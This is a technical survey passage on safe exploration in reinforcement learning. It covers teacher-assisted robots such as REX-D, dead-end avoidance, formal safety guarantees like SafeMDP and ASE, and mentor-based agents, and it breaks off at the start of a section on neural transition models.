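Martínez and colleagues wanted a robot to get the experiences it needs, such as a flat tyre with a spare at hand, without exploring much more. They kept REX's shared counts and low threshold, and added a teacher whom the robot asks for help only when necessary.

### Asking when there is no plan

REX-D (relational exploration with demonstrations) follows the E3 version of REX, but when it finds no plan in a known state, it asks the teacher for a demonstration instead of trying to reach unknown states. The teacher carries out the best action for the current state and gives its name and arguments. The robot starts without a list of possible actions, so it also depends on the teacher to learn which actions it can take.

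A single successful demonstration can replace many failed attempts. Suppose an action for opening a box works only under the right combination of six true-or-false facts. A robot that tries combinations blindly may need $2^6 = 64$ attempts, and a failure doesn't show which fact was wrong. After one success, the robot can find out which facts matter in six tests by changing one fact at a time. For picking up a block in Exploding Blocksworld, where 16 facts might matter, the worst case falls from 65,536 attempts to 16.

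Real savings are smaller because most facts are irrelevant and a robot seldom meets the worst case. In Exploding Blocksworld, REX-D needed about 120 fewer exploratory actions than REX, and its teacher stepped in five to seven times, never after the fifth round. Martínez and colleagues report up to 60 per cent less exploration in some domains and a 35 per cent improvement in success rates in others. They acknowledge that the two systems are not directly comparable, since only REX-D had a teacher.

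REX-D does not ask for help when its plan is bad, so a driver on the short road asks only after getting stranded.

### Excuses

In their 2014 method, Martínez and colleagues used that moment to work out what had gone wrong. They borrowed an idea from *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010), in which Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues wanted a household robot to explain why it could not carry out an order. An excuse is a small change to the current state that would make the task solvable. A robot told to tidy a kitchen behind a locked door might explain that it could do so if the door were unlocked.

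An excuse may not simply make the goal true, and an acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. A good excuse is an acceptable one that no better excuse explains. For example, suppose a robot in a hall has to enter room 1, which is locked. The key to room 1 is in room 2, which is also locked, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. "If room 1 were unlocked" is an acceptable excuse but not a good one, because the robot could unlock room 1 itself if room 2 were open. "If room 2 were unlocked" and "if I had the key to room 2" each explain the other, so both count as good. When several good excuses remain, the one with the lowest cost under a cost function is chosen.

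Göbelbecker and colleagues proved that, for common planning languages, deciding whether an excuse exists is in the same complexity class as deciding whether a plan exists, if the excuse adds only a limited number of new objects. A robot with enough computing power to plan can therefore often look for excuses too.

### From an excuse to a warning

The 2014 algorithm turns an excuse into a warning about future actions:

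1. The robot finds no plan, and the teacher confirms that it is in a dead end.
2. The robot finds an excuse and notes which facts the excuse changes. For the stranded car, the excuse is that the tyre is not flat.
3. It marks as dangerous every rule whose outcomes include one of these facts. Moving can cause a flat tyre, so the rule for moving becomes dangerous.
4. Whenever it later plans to use a dangerous rule, it simulates each outcome and tries to plan from the resulting state.
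5. It adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that leave it in a dead end. If the total exceeds the risk it accepts for that rule, it asks the teacher before acting.

For a dangerous rule $r$ in state $s$, the total in step 5 is

$$p_{\text{dead}}(s,r) = \sum_{i\,:\,s'_i \text{ is a dead end}} p_{r,i}$$

where $p_{r,i}$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $s'_i$ is the state it produces. The accepted risk starts at zero, so the robot initially asks about any danger it can foresee. The teacher either demonstrates a safer action or approves the planned one. After an approval, the robot raises the accepted risk to slightly above $p_{\text{dead}}$, so that it doesn't keep asking about risks that nobody can avoid.

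On the short road in Triangle Tireworld, $p_{\text{dead}}$ is 0.35, so the car asks the teacher, who directs it to the road with spares. If it gets a flat there, it finds no plan, so it asks again and the teacher demonstrates a tyre change. From then on, the car can plan a recovery from a simulated flat on that road, so $p_{\text{dead}}$ is zero there and it drives on without asking.

Because the accepted risk starts at zero, the robot's probabilities don't have to be accurate. Suppose the robot from the grid world has marked "east" as dangerous, but still treats ice and level floor as one context and so estimates the chance of sliding at 7 per cent instead of 20. Before stepping east from the ice, it would still simulate a slide onto the slope, find no plan from there and ask the teacher. On an ordinary square with level floor to the south, a simulated slide does no harm, so the robot would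 not ask.

But the robot must have learned that the outcome is possible. If the rule learner has classified rare slides as noise, the robot cannot simulate them. The search for excuses also leaves out noise and unlikely outcomes, so the robot may fail to trace a rare accident to the action that caused it.

### Tyres and pegs

In Triangle Tireworld, Martínez and colleagues found that this check raised REX-D's success rate from 88 to 98 per cent and required only about one extra demonstration.

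Their second test used the Cranfield benchmark, a standard assembly task in which a robot has to fit together the parts of an industrial piece in a certain order. For example, square pegs go in before the separator, and the front faceplate goes on last. All the pegs stood upright for the first ten rounds, but after that one lay on its side. The robot could try to place it directly, but the peg might then fall and roll out of reach. Standing it upright first was safer, but nobody had yet shown the robot how.

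REX-D alone did not request help from the teacher, because placing the peg directly sometimes worked and so counted as a plan. With the check for dangerous actions, the robot asked for confirmation, and the teacher showed it how to stand the peg upright. Its success rate rose above 90 per cent within 11 rounds of the change, with an average of 0.9 extra demonstrations over 500 simulated runs.

The researchers also ran the system on a real robot and published videos of it assembling the piece. They did no systematic experiments on the robot, so the success rates apply only to the simulator.

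### Looking for a safe plan first

The 2014 robot asks its teacher about every risky plan. In *Safe robot execution in model-based reinforcement learning*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2015) had the robot look for a safe alternative first and ask only if it found none. Martínez Martínez's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Learning relational models with human interaction for planning in robotics*, explains the extended method in detail.

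The robot keeps a library of dangerous facts, such as a flat tyre, with an accepted risk for each. Whenever it relearns its rules, it marks as dangerous those that can produce a fact in the library, so the warning remains even if the learner rewrites the rule that first caused the problem. If a plan looks too risky, the robot plans again without the dangerous rule. This helps little in a driving task, where the robot needs the rule for moving, but other tasks may have a different way to reach the goal.

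Martínez Martínez tested this on a real robot arm that cleared plates, cups and a spoon from a table. To limit trips to the kitchen, the robot did best to stack everything into one pile, but a badly built pile could fall. The tableware was plastic, and anything that fell from a considerable height counted as broken. The robot learned one model with the safety method and one without, each over eight rounds with a teacher, and then used each model 15 times.

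| | With the safety method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared the table in one pile, nothing broken | 67% | 60% |
| Cleared the table in one or two piles, nothing broken | 87% | 60% |
| Broke at least one object | 13% | 40% |

In a fifth of its runs, the robot with the safety method left two piles because combining them was not worth the risk. The method is meant to produce this behaviour, but the evidence is weak. The robot broke something in two runs with the method and six without it. If the two models were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur in about one comparison in five. The experiment also compared only one learned model of each kind, so it can't show how much the result depends on what happened during those eight rounds.

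### Setting a minimum standard

REX-D accepts any plan that can reach the goal. With V-MIN, Martínez and colleagues let the teacher set a minimum value, $V_{\min}$, that a plan has to achieve. The robot explores in the style of R-MAX, but its model contains an extra action, asking the teacher, which is worth exactly $V_{\min}$. The robot therefore asks whenever it expects both its known plans and further exploration to yield less than $V_{\min}$.

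Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, with no discounting, and the short road succeeds 65 per cent of the time. With $V_{\min} = 0.9$, a driver that has learned this risk will ask for help rather than accept the short road. With $V_{\min} = 0.6$, it will take the short road indefinitely.

In Triangle Tireworld, V-MIN always learned the safe policy. It needed an average of 3.87 demonstrations, compared with 2.65 for REX-D. But the researchers had set $V_{\min}$ slightly below the value of the optimal policy. This requires knowing how good the best plan can be, as in the basic version of E3. The robot must also know the reward function in advance.

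Martínez and colleagues reply that the teacher can start with a low standard and raise it until the robot behaves well enough. They tested this in a simulated version of the table-clearing task:

| Minimum value | Average number of demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.39 |
| 2.2 | 5.34 |
| 3.2 | 8.09 |
| Raised in steps from 1.2 to 3.2 | 8.18 |

Raising the standard in steps took hardly any more demonstrations than setting it at 3.2 from the start. This answers the objection in settings where poor performance does little harm, such as a simulator. But a teacher who first sets the standard too low for a real driver may discover the mistake only when the car is stranded.

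### Dead ends without a teacher

*First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems* (Ng and Petrick, 2022) uses neither a teacher nor a transition model. Its agent learns values directly and keeps a separate list of actions that have led to dead ends, replacing the names of particular objects with variables. After one accident, it can therefore avoid moving without a spare to any place that has none, including places on other maps.

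Barring the last action is sometimes not enough. Suppose a car drives from A to B to C, gets a flat and is stranded, so the agent bars the move from B to C. Next time, it goes from B to D, where it has a flat and uses the only spare. The only road from D leads to C, where it has another flat and is stranded again. Barring the move from D to C would leave it with no way out of D. The agent therefore works backwards to the last state where it had another option, A, and bars the move from A to B.

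Ng and Petrick proved that their method bars only actions that could lead to a dead end. The proof assumes that objects the action does not name are interchangeable with others of the same type. In a large Triangle Tireworld problem, the full method learned the optimal policy in only a few rounds, and almost immediately when it used descriptions carried over from a smaller map. In a second domain, where a robot may run low on energy while inspecting objects, carrying descriptions over reduced the number of dead ends but did not increase the reward. Both results are averages of only ten runs.

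In the inspection task, they also tried a simpler remedy, penalising dead ends. The robot could run low on energy only after moving, so it sometimes learned not to move and instead docked and undocked repeatedly.

The method bars any action that might lead to a dead end, and assumes that some policy is certain to avoid dead ends. On Everest, where every route is risky, it would bar each route after an accident there, without comparing the routes' risks. In the method of Martínez and colleagues, a teacher can approve the least dangerous route.

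### What the robot still has to risk

All these methods usually need at least one failure. The stranded car learns that moving is dangerous only after it has had a flat without a spare, and Ng and Petrick's agent also starts with an empty list. The methods of Martínez and colleagues aim to stop a robot from repeating an error, which is a weaker goal than preventing the first one. Generalising makes each failure more useful, because one stranding is enough to mark moving as dangerous on every road. Learning this way is reasonable when the failure only leaves a peg on the floor, but not when it destroys the robot.

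The methods with a teacher also depend on how competent the teacher is. Martínez and colleagues assume that the teacher follows the optimal policy, and in most of their experiments the teacher was a program that planned with the correct rules. They say REX-D can also work with an imperfect teacher who still achieves the goal. Poor demonstrations may lead to a worse policy, but the robot will keep exploring and asking until it can reach the goal.

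That reply covers poor demonstrations but not mistaken approvals. An approval permanently raises the risk the robot accepts for the whole rule or, in the later version, for the dangerous fact. Even a correct approval can therefore mislead the robot. Suppose a car that cannot yet change a tyre plans to move along the safe road. It calculates a risk of 0.35, and the teacher, who knows about the spares, approves. The car will then accept the same risk on the short road without asking. The success rate of 98 per cent suggests this seldom did lasting harm in Triangle Tireworld, perhaps because the car soon learned to change a tyre.

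The 2014 method treats every dangerous rule as known, however few trials support it. Martínez and colleagues explain that exploring such a rule in unfamiliar states could lead to the same dead ends. But if a robot drops a peg in one of its first two attempts, it may keep overestimating the risk, because it will not repeat the action just to improve its estimate. Danihelka had noted the same problem with pessimistic predictions. The later version allows exploration when the risk is below the accepted level, but that level starts at zero, so the robot still needs the teacher's approval first.

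## Guarantees against irreversible mistakes, 2012 to 2026

From 2012 onwards, several groups tried to prove that an agent can explore without ever entering a dead end. Most of their methods rely on generalisation, in which the agent learns what a dangerous action would do from a similar, harmless one. The proofs all assume that the agent already knows something about its environment, or that it can ask someone who does.

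### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show why an agent with no prior information cannot be guaranteed to avoid an irreversible mistake. The agent must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and which to low reward forever (Hell). Swapping the two outcomes gives an equally possible problem. Whatever rule the agent uses to choose, it goes to Hell with a probability of at least one half in at least one of the two versions.

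No algorithm can avoid irreversible mistakes in every unknown environment, so every guarantee needs an assumption that rules out the general case. Most of the literature assumes that the agent can recover from any error, or compares the agent only with the best policy from whatever state it has reached, as PAC-MDP guarantees do. The alternatives are to give the agent some knowledge in advance or to let it ask for help.

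### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about agents that start with almost no assumptions. Their agent has to end up acting optimally in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. "Optimally" again means only as well as possible from its current position. Even so, such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or incapacitated. The argument goes as follows:

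1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action several times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would reward the next attempt with the maximum forever. The agent's experience cannot rule this environment out.
3. In that environment, the agent would fall short of the optimum for good. To be optimal everywhere, it therefore has to try again, however often it has tried before.
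4. If one of these courses of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and it has to keep trying.

The agent avoids destruction only if it eventually stops getting opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act. The proof also requires a "No Heaven" assumption, that the real environment never offers near-maximum reward forever. Otherwise the agent could find such a reward and stop exploring.

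To survive, an agent must therefore leave some things untried, and it may miss something better as a result. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that does this by weighing probabilities. One action always pays 0.5. The other has a 50 per cent chance of never paying; otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Trying the second action at the outset is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will never pay rises to 102 in 103, and another attempt is no longer worth the lost reward.

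The theorem covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment. An agent that assumes all slopes behave alike can rule out the environment in which the hundredth slope leads to paradise, so it does not need to try that slope. Under-exploration is harmless in this case if the assumption is true.

### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines a policy as safe at level δ if an agent following it, when recalled at a random time, can return to its home state with a probability of at least δ. A novice pilot of a model helicopter similarly stays low enough to land safely at any moment.

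The agent doesn't know its environment, so it uses a belief, a probability distribution over possible transition models. It needs a single return policy that works in enough of those models. Suppose a robot enters a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and doesn't know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the robot has only an even chance of taking it.

Averaging the possible models also gives the wrong answer. For example, a robot may be in a room whose door either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push has a 50 per cent chance of opening the door, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get out eventually. In reality, the robot has a 50 per cent chance of being trapped permanently.

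Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. They therefore plan in the averaged model but add a penalty for uncertainty. In their terrain problems, a move with an estimated probability $p$ of being possible receives a penalty of $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for an even chance and zero for a certainty. The resulting policies are provably safe but more cautious than necessary.

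This only works if the agent can learn about a state-action pair before trying it. In the terrain problems, the height of a square determines whether the agent can climb onto it from each of its neighbours. The agent therefore learns about several moves at once when it sees the square from a distance.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much the rover's exploration reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

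| Required probability of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. So in an environment with dead ends, some caution helps even an agent whose only goal is to explore. Of the safety levels tested, 70 per cent gave the most exploration. Stricter requirements reduced it, and a requirement of 100 per cent made safe exploration impossible.

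A 98 per cent probability of safety may be less reassuring than it sounds, because the agent replans after every step. If 100 decisions each carried an independent 2 per cent risk of failure, the agent would have a 13 per cent chance of surviving them all.

### Inferring safety from nearby states

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, sought a guarantee that covers all of the agent's exploration. In their setting, the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value, and the agent must avoid states whose value is below a threshold $h$. The agent starts in a small set of states it knows are safe, and gets noisy measurements of safety values only at the states it visits.

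The agent generalises by assuming that safety changes gradually. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, turns the measurements into a range of plausible values for every state. Let $l(s')$ be the lower end of that range for a state $s'$ in the current safe set. If safety changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$, another state $s$ must be safe whenever

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

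SafeMDP infers which states are safe by using a limit on how quickly safety can change between them. For example, suppose a square is safe if its safety value is at least 0, and the value changes by at most 1 per metre. If one square has a value of at least 3, every square within 3 metres of it is safe. The agent may enter a new state only if it also has a safe route there and a safe route back. Among the states that meet these conditions and might enlarge the safe set, SafeMDP measures the one whose safety value is most uncertain.

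Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything that any algorithm could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. They then tested it on a 120 by 70 metre stretch of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. After 525 measurements, it had explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area.

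They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the requirement to return, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. When it considered only whether it could return and ignored steepness, it crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. Without the search for states that would enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored only a small area.

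These runs did not use the settings in the proof, which would have made the rover too cautious. The researchers used narrower ranges and tuned the model to get safety and satisfactory exploration. The experiment therefore supports the design but does not test the guarantee.

The assumption that safety varies smoothly from place to place fits hillsides better than the robot's floor, where ice lies next to level squares. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee safety if the safety value can change suddenly and unpredictably.

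### The practice tightrope

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) presents Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm for environments where the agent does not know what its actions do and outcomes are partly random. The agent learns about a risky action by first trying similar actions where it is safe to do so. The paper points out that anyone planning to walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers, as Philippe Petit did in 1974, would first practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground.

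The designer supplies two functions. The analogy function $\alpha$ matches the outcomes of one state-action pair with those of another. If a step on the practice rope takes the walker to position 5, the matching outcome is position 5 on the real rope. The distance bound $\Delta$ limits how much the probabilities of matching outcomes can differ in total:

$$\sum_{s'} \big|\,T(s' \mid s,a) - T(\alpha(s') \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\,\big| \;\le\; \Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big)$$

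Here $(s,a)$ and $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ are the two pairs, and $\alpha(s')$ is the outcome of the second pair that matches $s'$. If the ropes behave identically, $\Delta = 0$. On the robot's floor, the action "east" taken from the ice is 0.2 less likely to move the robot east than it is from level ground, and 0.2 more likely to send it south, so a correct bound must be at least 0.4.

With this arrangement, the designer does not have to sort states into groups, as a context requires, because two pairs can be similar to any degree. The agent estimates each pair's outcome probabilities with a margin of error that shrinks with more trials. It can also borrow another pair's estimate, adding $\Delta$ to the margin, and it uses whichever estimate has the smaller margin.

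The agent needs these estimates mainly to find out which outcomes are possible. It knows a number $\tau$ such that every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\tau$, so once the margin is below $\tau/2$, it can tell which states an action might lead to. For the robot's twelve squares, with $\tau = 0.2$ and a failure probability of one in a thousand per estimate, the formula in the paper requires about 3,000 trials of a pair. This is far more than the two or three REX needed, but the robot can make all of them on ordinary floor.

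### Where the agent can stay safe

Roderick and colleagues assume that the agent knows which actions are dangerous immediately, because those have negative rewards. It has to work out which actions might later leave it with only dangerous ones. They use three definitions for sets of state-action pairs:

- A set is **closed** if every possible outcome of every pair in it is a state that also has an action in the set. An agent that starts inside and uses only actions from the set never has to leave.
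- A closed set is **communicating** if the agent can get from any state in it to any other without leaving.
- A closed set is **safe** if none of its pairs has a negative reward.

A safe set contains pairs of states and actions, so the ice itself is neither safe nor unsafe. On the robot's floor, the set can include moving north from the ice, because that leads back to the top row, but not moving east, because that may lead to the slope.

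Moldovan and Abbeel had argued against defining safety by sets of state-action pairs. They showed that an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but not repeatedly, so safety depends on the whole policy. ASE avoids this problem by allowing no risk inside the set, so it cannot choose between unavoidable risks. If the walker could fall on any attempt, however skilled, the real rope could never be part of a safe set, even after practice.

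ASE also requires that the agent be able to return to its starting set. Otherwise the agent might enter a "safe island", where it can stay out of danger but has no proven way to leave. A safe way out might exist, but the island might have no similar actions to practise on. The agent would then stay there forever, receiving less reward than it could elsewhere.

This rule also excludes harmless steps that can't be undone. Taken literally, it would stop the robot from reaching its goal, because the run ends there. To allow this, the designer would have to count the restart as a way back.

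### Three policies

ASE starts with a safe set from the designer and switches between three policies as it enlarges the set:

1. The **goal policy** is the best plan under optimistic assumptions about everything uncertain. The agent follows it only if every pair that the plan might visit lies in the safe set.
2. If some of those pairs lie outside, the agent uses the **exploration policy**. It considers the first unproven pairs on the planned route and the possible ways back from them. It then practises similar pairs inside the safe set.
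3. Once it has proved the whole route safe, the **switching policy** takes it from its practice area back to the route.

The tightrope walker's best plan is to cross the real rope, but its first step there is not yet proven safe, so it practises walking and turning round on the low rope. When it knows every possible outcome of these moves, it transfers the results to the real rope, adds the crossing to its safe set and starts across. If it finds nothing suitable to practise on, it marks the step as unsafe and plans a different route.

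In R-MAX, an optimistic value is enough to make the agent try a state-action pair. ASE also uses optimism to choose what to explore, but the agent tries a pair only after the algorithm has proved it safe.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Roderick and colleagues call an algorithm Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, two things hold. The agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. It also falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best safe policy on only a polynomial number of steps. That number may depend on the usual quantities, on $1/\tau$, and on the time it takes to travel between states. ASE meets this standard under five assumptions:

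1. The agent starts inside a safe, communicating set that it knows.
2. The set of all pairs from which it could safely return is also communicating.
3. Within any communicating set, the agent can reach any state in a polynomial number of steps with a probability of at least one half.
4. It knows $\tau$, or a lower bound for it.
5. Whatever safe set the agent has reached so far, each safe pair at its edge has a return path that the agent can study from inside. Every pair on that path must either be in the set already or have a counterpart there at a distance of at most $\tau/4$.

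The fifth assumption is the most demanding. Since every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\tau$, two pairs this close must have exactly the same possible outcomes. For the robot, the limit is 0.05, so it could never use the ice as practice for level floor, or the reverse. Roderick and colleagues argue that optimality requires an assumption this strong. Without one, the agent might be unable to prove that a better route is safe, and so would never take it.

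As with earlier algorithms, the theorem requires far more trials than anyone would run. For the robot's floor with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives on the order of 100 million trials per pair, ignoring constants. Roderick and colleagues did not try to find a tight bound, and they chose more realistic settings for their experiments.

### Analogies without caution

They tested ASE in a grid world of five islands surrounded by dangerous squares, which the agent could jump across, and in a platform game where a bad jump could make falling off an edge unavoidable. For comparison, they ran R-MAX, ε-greedy and MBIE, an optimistic algorithm that explores only where a promising plan might lead. They also gave these three methods the analogies, because exploring without them would have taken too long. The table shows how many unsafe states each method entered.

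| | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and other safe methods | 0 | 0 |

All the methods could generalise, but not all of them kept the agent safe. The safe methods all treated a state-action pair as forbidden until it was proven safe. ASE took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other safe methods, which were versions of R-MAX, ε-greedy and ASE that also stayed within a proven safe set but did not concentrate on the route to the goal.

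### When the distance bound is wrong

ASE's proof depends on the designer's distance bound. Suppose the designer overlooks the ice and sets the distance between "east" there and "east" on level floor to 0 instead of 0.4. About 3,000 successful moves on level floor then lead the robot to conclude, wrongly, that "east" on the ice has only one possible outcome. It adds the pair to its safe set and crosses, though it still has a one-in-five chance of sliding.

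If someone rescues the robot from the slope, the slide does not correct the model. With a distance of 0, the robot uses whichever of the two estimates is based on more trials, and for a long time that is the estimate from level floor. The published algorithm also never removes pairs from the safe set, so this pair would stay there even if the estimate changed.

A bound that is too large instead makes the robot explore too little. If the designer set the distance between all squares to 0.4, no estimate carried over from another square would be precise enough to prove anything safe, and the robot would stay in its starting set. A cautious designer should therefore overestimate distances and accept somewhat less exploration.

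The platform game had surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, and the analogies applied only between states on the same surface. The designers had already made the distinction that the robot on the floor lacks. ASE's perfect record shows that it uses correct analogies safely, but not how often designers supply them.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A mentor can supply the missing knowledge while the agent is running. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control for a while when it expects to learn a lot, and otherwise follows the plan that looks best. They proved that the chance of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor.

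Mentee was tested on grids of 100 squares, where each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than this mentor and better than three agents designed to become optimal in every environment, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

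This guarantee covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues warn that poor generalisation could still lead Mentee to destruction while it follows its own plan. Kosoy's 2019 method avoids this by letting the agent take an action in a state only after it has seen the mentor take that action there, but this prevents the agent from generalising at all.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues let the agent generalise from the mentor's advice, but only over short distances. Their setting has no restarts and may have infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same state twice. The agent receives no information about rewards and learns only from what the mentor does. At each step it proceeds as follows:

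1. A policy trained on the mentor's earlier answers proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer.

The agent also occasionally asks at random, to keep improving its policy. The robots in Martínez and colleagues' work asked when they had no plan or foresaw a dead end, which required a transition model that already included the danger. This agent asks when a state is unfamiliar, so it does not need to know what might go wrong there.

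The proof relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\lVert T(\cdot \mid s, \pi^m(s)) - T(\cdot \mid s, \pi^m(s')) \rVert_{TV} \;\le\; L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

The left side is the most that following the advice for $s'$ while in $s$ can change the probability of any set of next states. It may be at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one should suit the other. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of distance would have to place them far apart.

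The measure of success is regret, the difference between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's when both start in the same state. Each then follows its own trajectory, so regret keeps growing if the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoided. Ordinary PAC-MDP guarantees don't penalise the agent for this, because they compare it with an optimal policy starting from whatever state the agent has reached, even if that state is a trap.

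For a run of $N$ steps in which $n$ numbers describe each state, Plaut and colleagues proved that both the regret and the number of requests for help grow no faster than about

$$N^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

The exponent is below 1, so average regret per step and the share of steps with a request both approach zero as runs get longer. This happens because the agent uses a stricter standard of similarity in longer runs. It makes more mistakes in familiar states, but the harm from each one shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such result for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible errors. The result also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known and reasonably simple class.

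The agent becomes independent very slowly when states are complicated. Ignoring constants, the formula allows it to request help on 3 per cent of a million steps if one number describes the state, and on 53 per cent if ten numbers do. With ten numbers, the share would fall to 1 per cent only after $10^{44}$ steps.

The agent does not need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. If the agent measured zero distance between the ice and a level square where the mentor goes east, it would go east on the ice without asking the mentor.

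*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act, which earns no reward but does no harm. If its inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent can bring its average regret to zero. If every input is very different from those it knows, no agent can do this, because it has no safe way to find out where acting would earn a reward.

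### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do without a designer's measure of similarity. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as a large negative number $-L$. After long experience of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, and also at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$.

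Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent does nearly as well as the best of its mentors, or better, on all but roughly $N^{2/3}$ of the first $N$ steps. They also proved that the agent's own plan never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has caused it before. An event is simple in this sense if a short program could recognise it from the record of the agent's actions and observations. Stepping onto ice would qualify if the robot's sensors could tell ice from level floor, but not otherwise.

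The guarantee is only as good as the mentors, although they need to recognise only a safe action, not every dangerous one. It does not cover dangers that take a long program to describe. The random handovers become rare only slowly, because each one lasts longer than the last. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the schedule in the proof, the agent would still follow a mentor on nearly a fifth of its steps after a million steps, and on about 3 per cent after a billion. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined, because it would have to weigh every computable environment.

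## Neural models and the actions they have not seen, 2018 to 2026

The guarantees so far require someone to specify which states are alike, measure the distance between them, or stand by to help. Many recent agents learn without any of this. Their transition model is a neural network, a function with many weights, which training adjusts so that the predictions fit the data. Every prediction uses the same weights, so a trial in one state also changes the predictions for other states, and nobody chooses which ones. The network groups states implicitly, with no list of contexts that a designer could check or a learner could split.

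A network also gives a prediction for every state-action pair, including those the agent has never tried. The prediction alone does not show how many times, if any, the agent has tried that pair.

### The fallen tree

In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) illustrate what an agent can gain from such predictions. An agent has seen that it can cross a stream on a fallen tree to reach food. On another occasion it pushed over a decaying tree and gained nothing, because there was no food nearby. If it then finds a decaying tree standing beside a stream, with food on the other side, it should push the tree over and cross to reach the food.

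Model-free agents with neural networks usually learn by experience replay, storing their real steps and training on them repeatedly. Replay will teach this agent that a fallen tree with food across the stream is valuable. But the agent has never pushed a tree in front of food, so no stored step connects pushing with that state. A transition model that treats the tree and the food separately can predict the missing step, because pushing makes the tree fall whether or not there is food, and the food stays where it is. The agent can then train on this imagined step as if it had happened.

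The prediction is still a guess. If this tree is too short to reach the other bank, it is a false generalisation.

### Models and value functions

Value functions generalise too, so it is not obvious why an agent should need a model. Young and colleagues answer this with a theorem about environments without randomness in which the agent knows the rewards. Let $D$ be the steps it has recorded. Two sets of value functions are compatible with them:

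- $H_B(D)$ contains those that satisfy the Bellman equation at every recorded step.
- $H_M(D)$ contains those that are optimal under some transition model that fits every recorded step.

By the theorem, $H_M(D) \subseteq H_B(D)$, so learning a model first always rules out at least as many wrong value functions, and sometimes more. If the agent allows every state-action pair to behave independently of the others, as R-MAX does, the two sets are equal and a model gives no advantage.

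The example in their proof amounts to a puzzle with two switches. The agent makes two moves, pressing one button each time, and earns a reward of 1 if both switches are on at the end. One button flips the first switch, another flips the second, and a third does nothing. The agent knows that the switches don't affect each other, but not what the buttons do. It has tried each button as a first move, once with both switches off and once with both on.

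These six trials show what every button does to each switch in either position, so only one model fits. In this model, an agent that starts with both switches off can earn the reward by pressing the first two buttons in turn, but no first move earns a reward directly. So a value function that is zero everywhere except in the final state with both switches on satisfies the Bellman equation at all six steps. An agent that learned this value function would have no reason to prefer one button to another.

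### What a plain network infers

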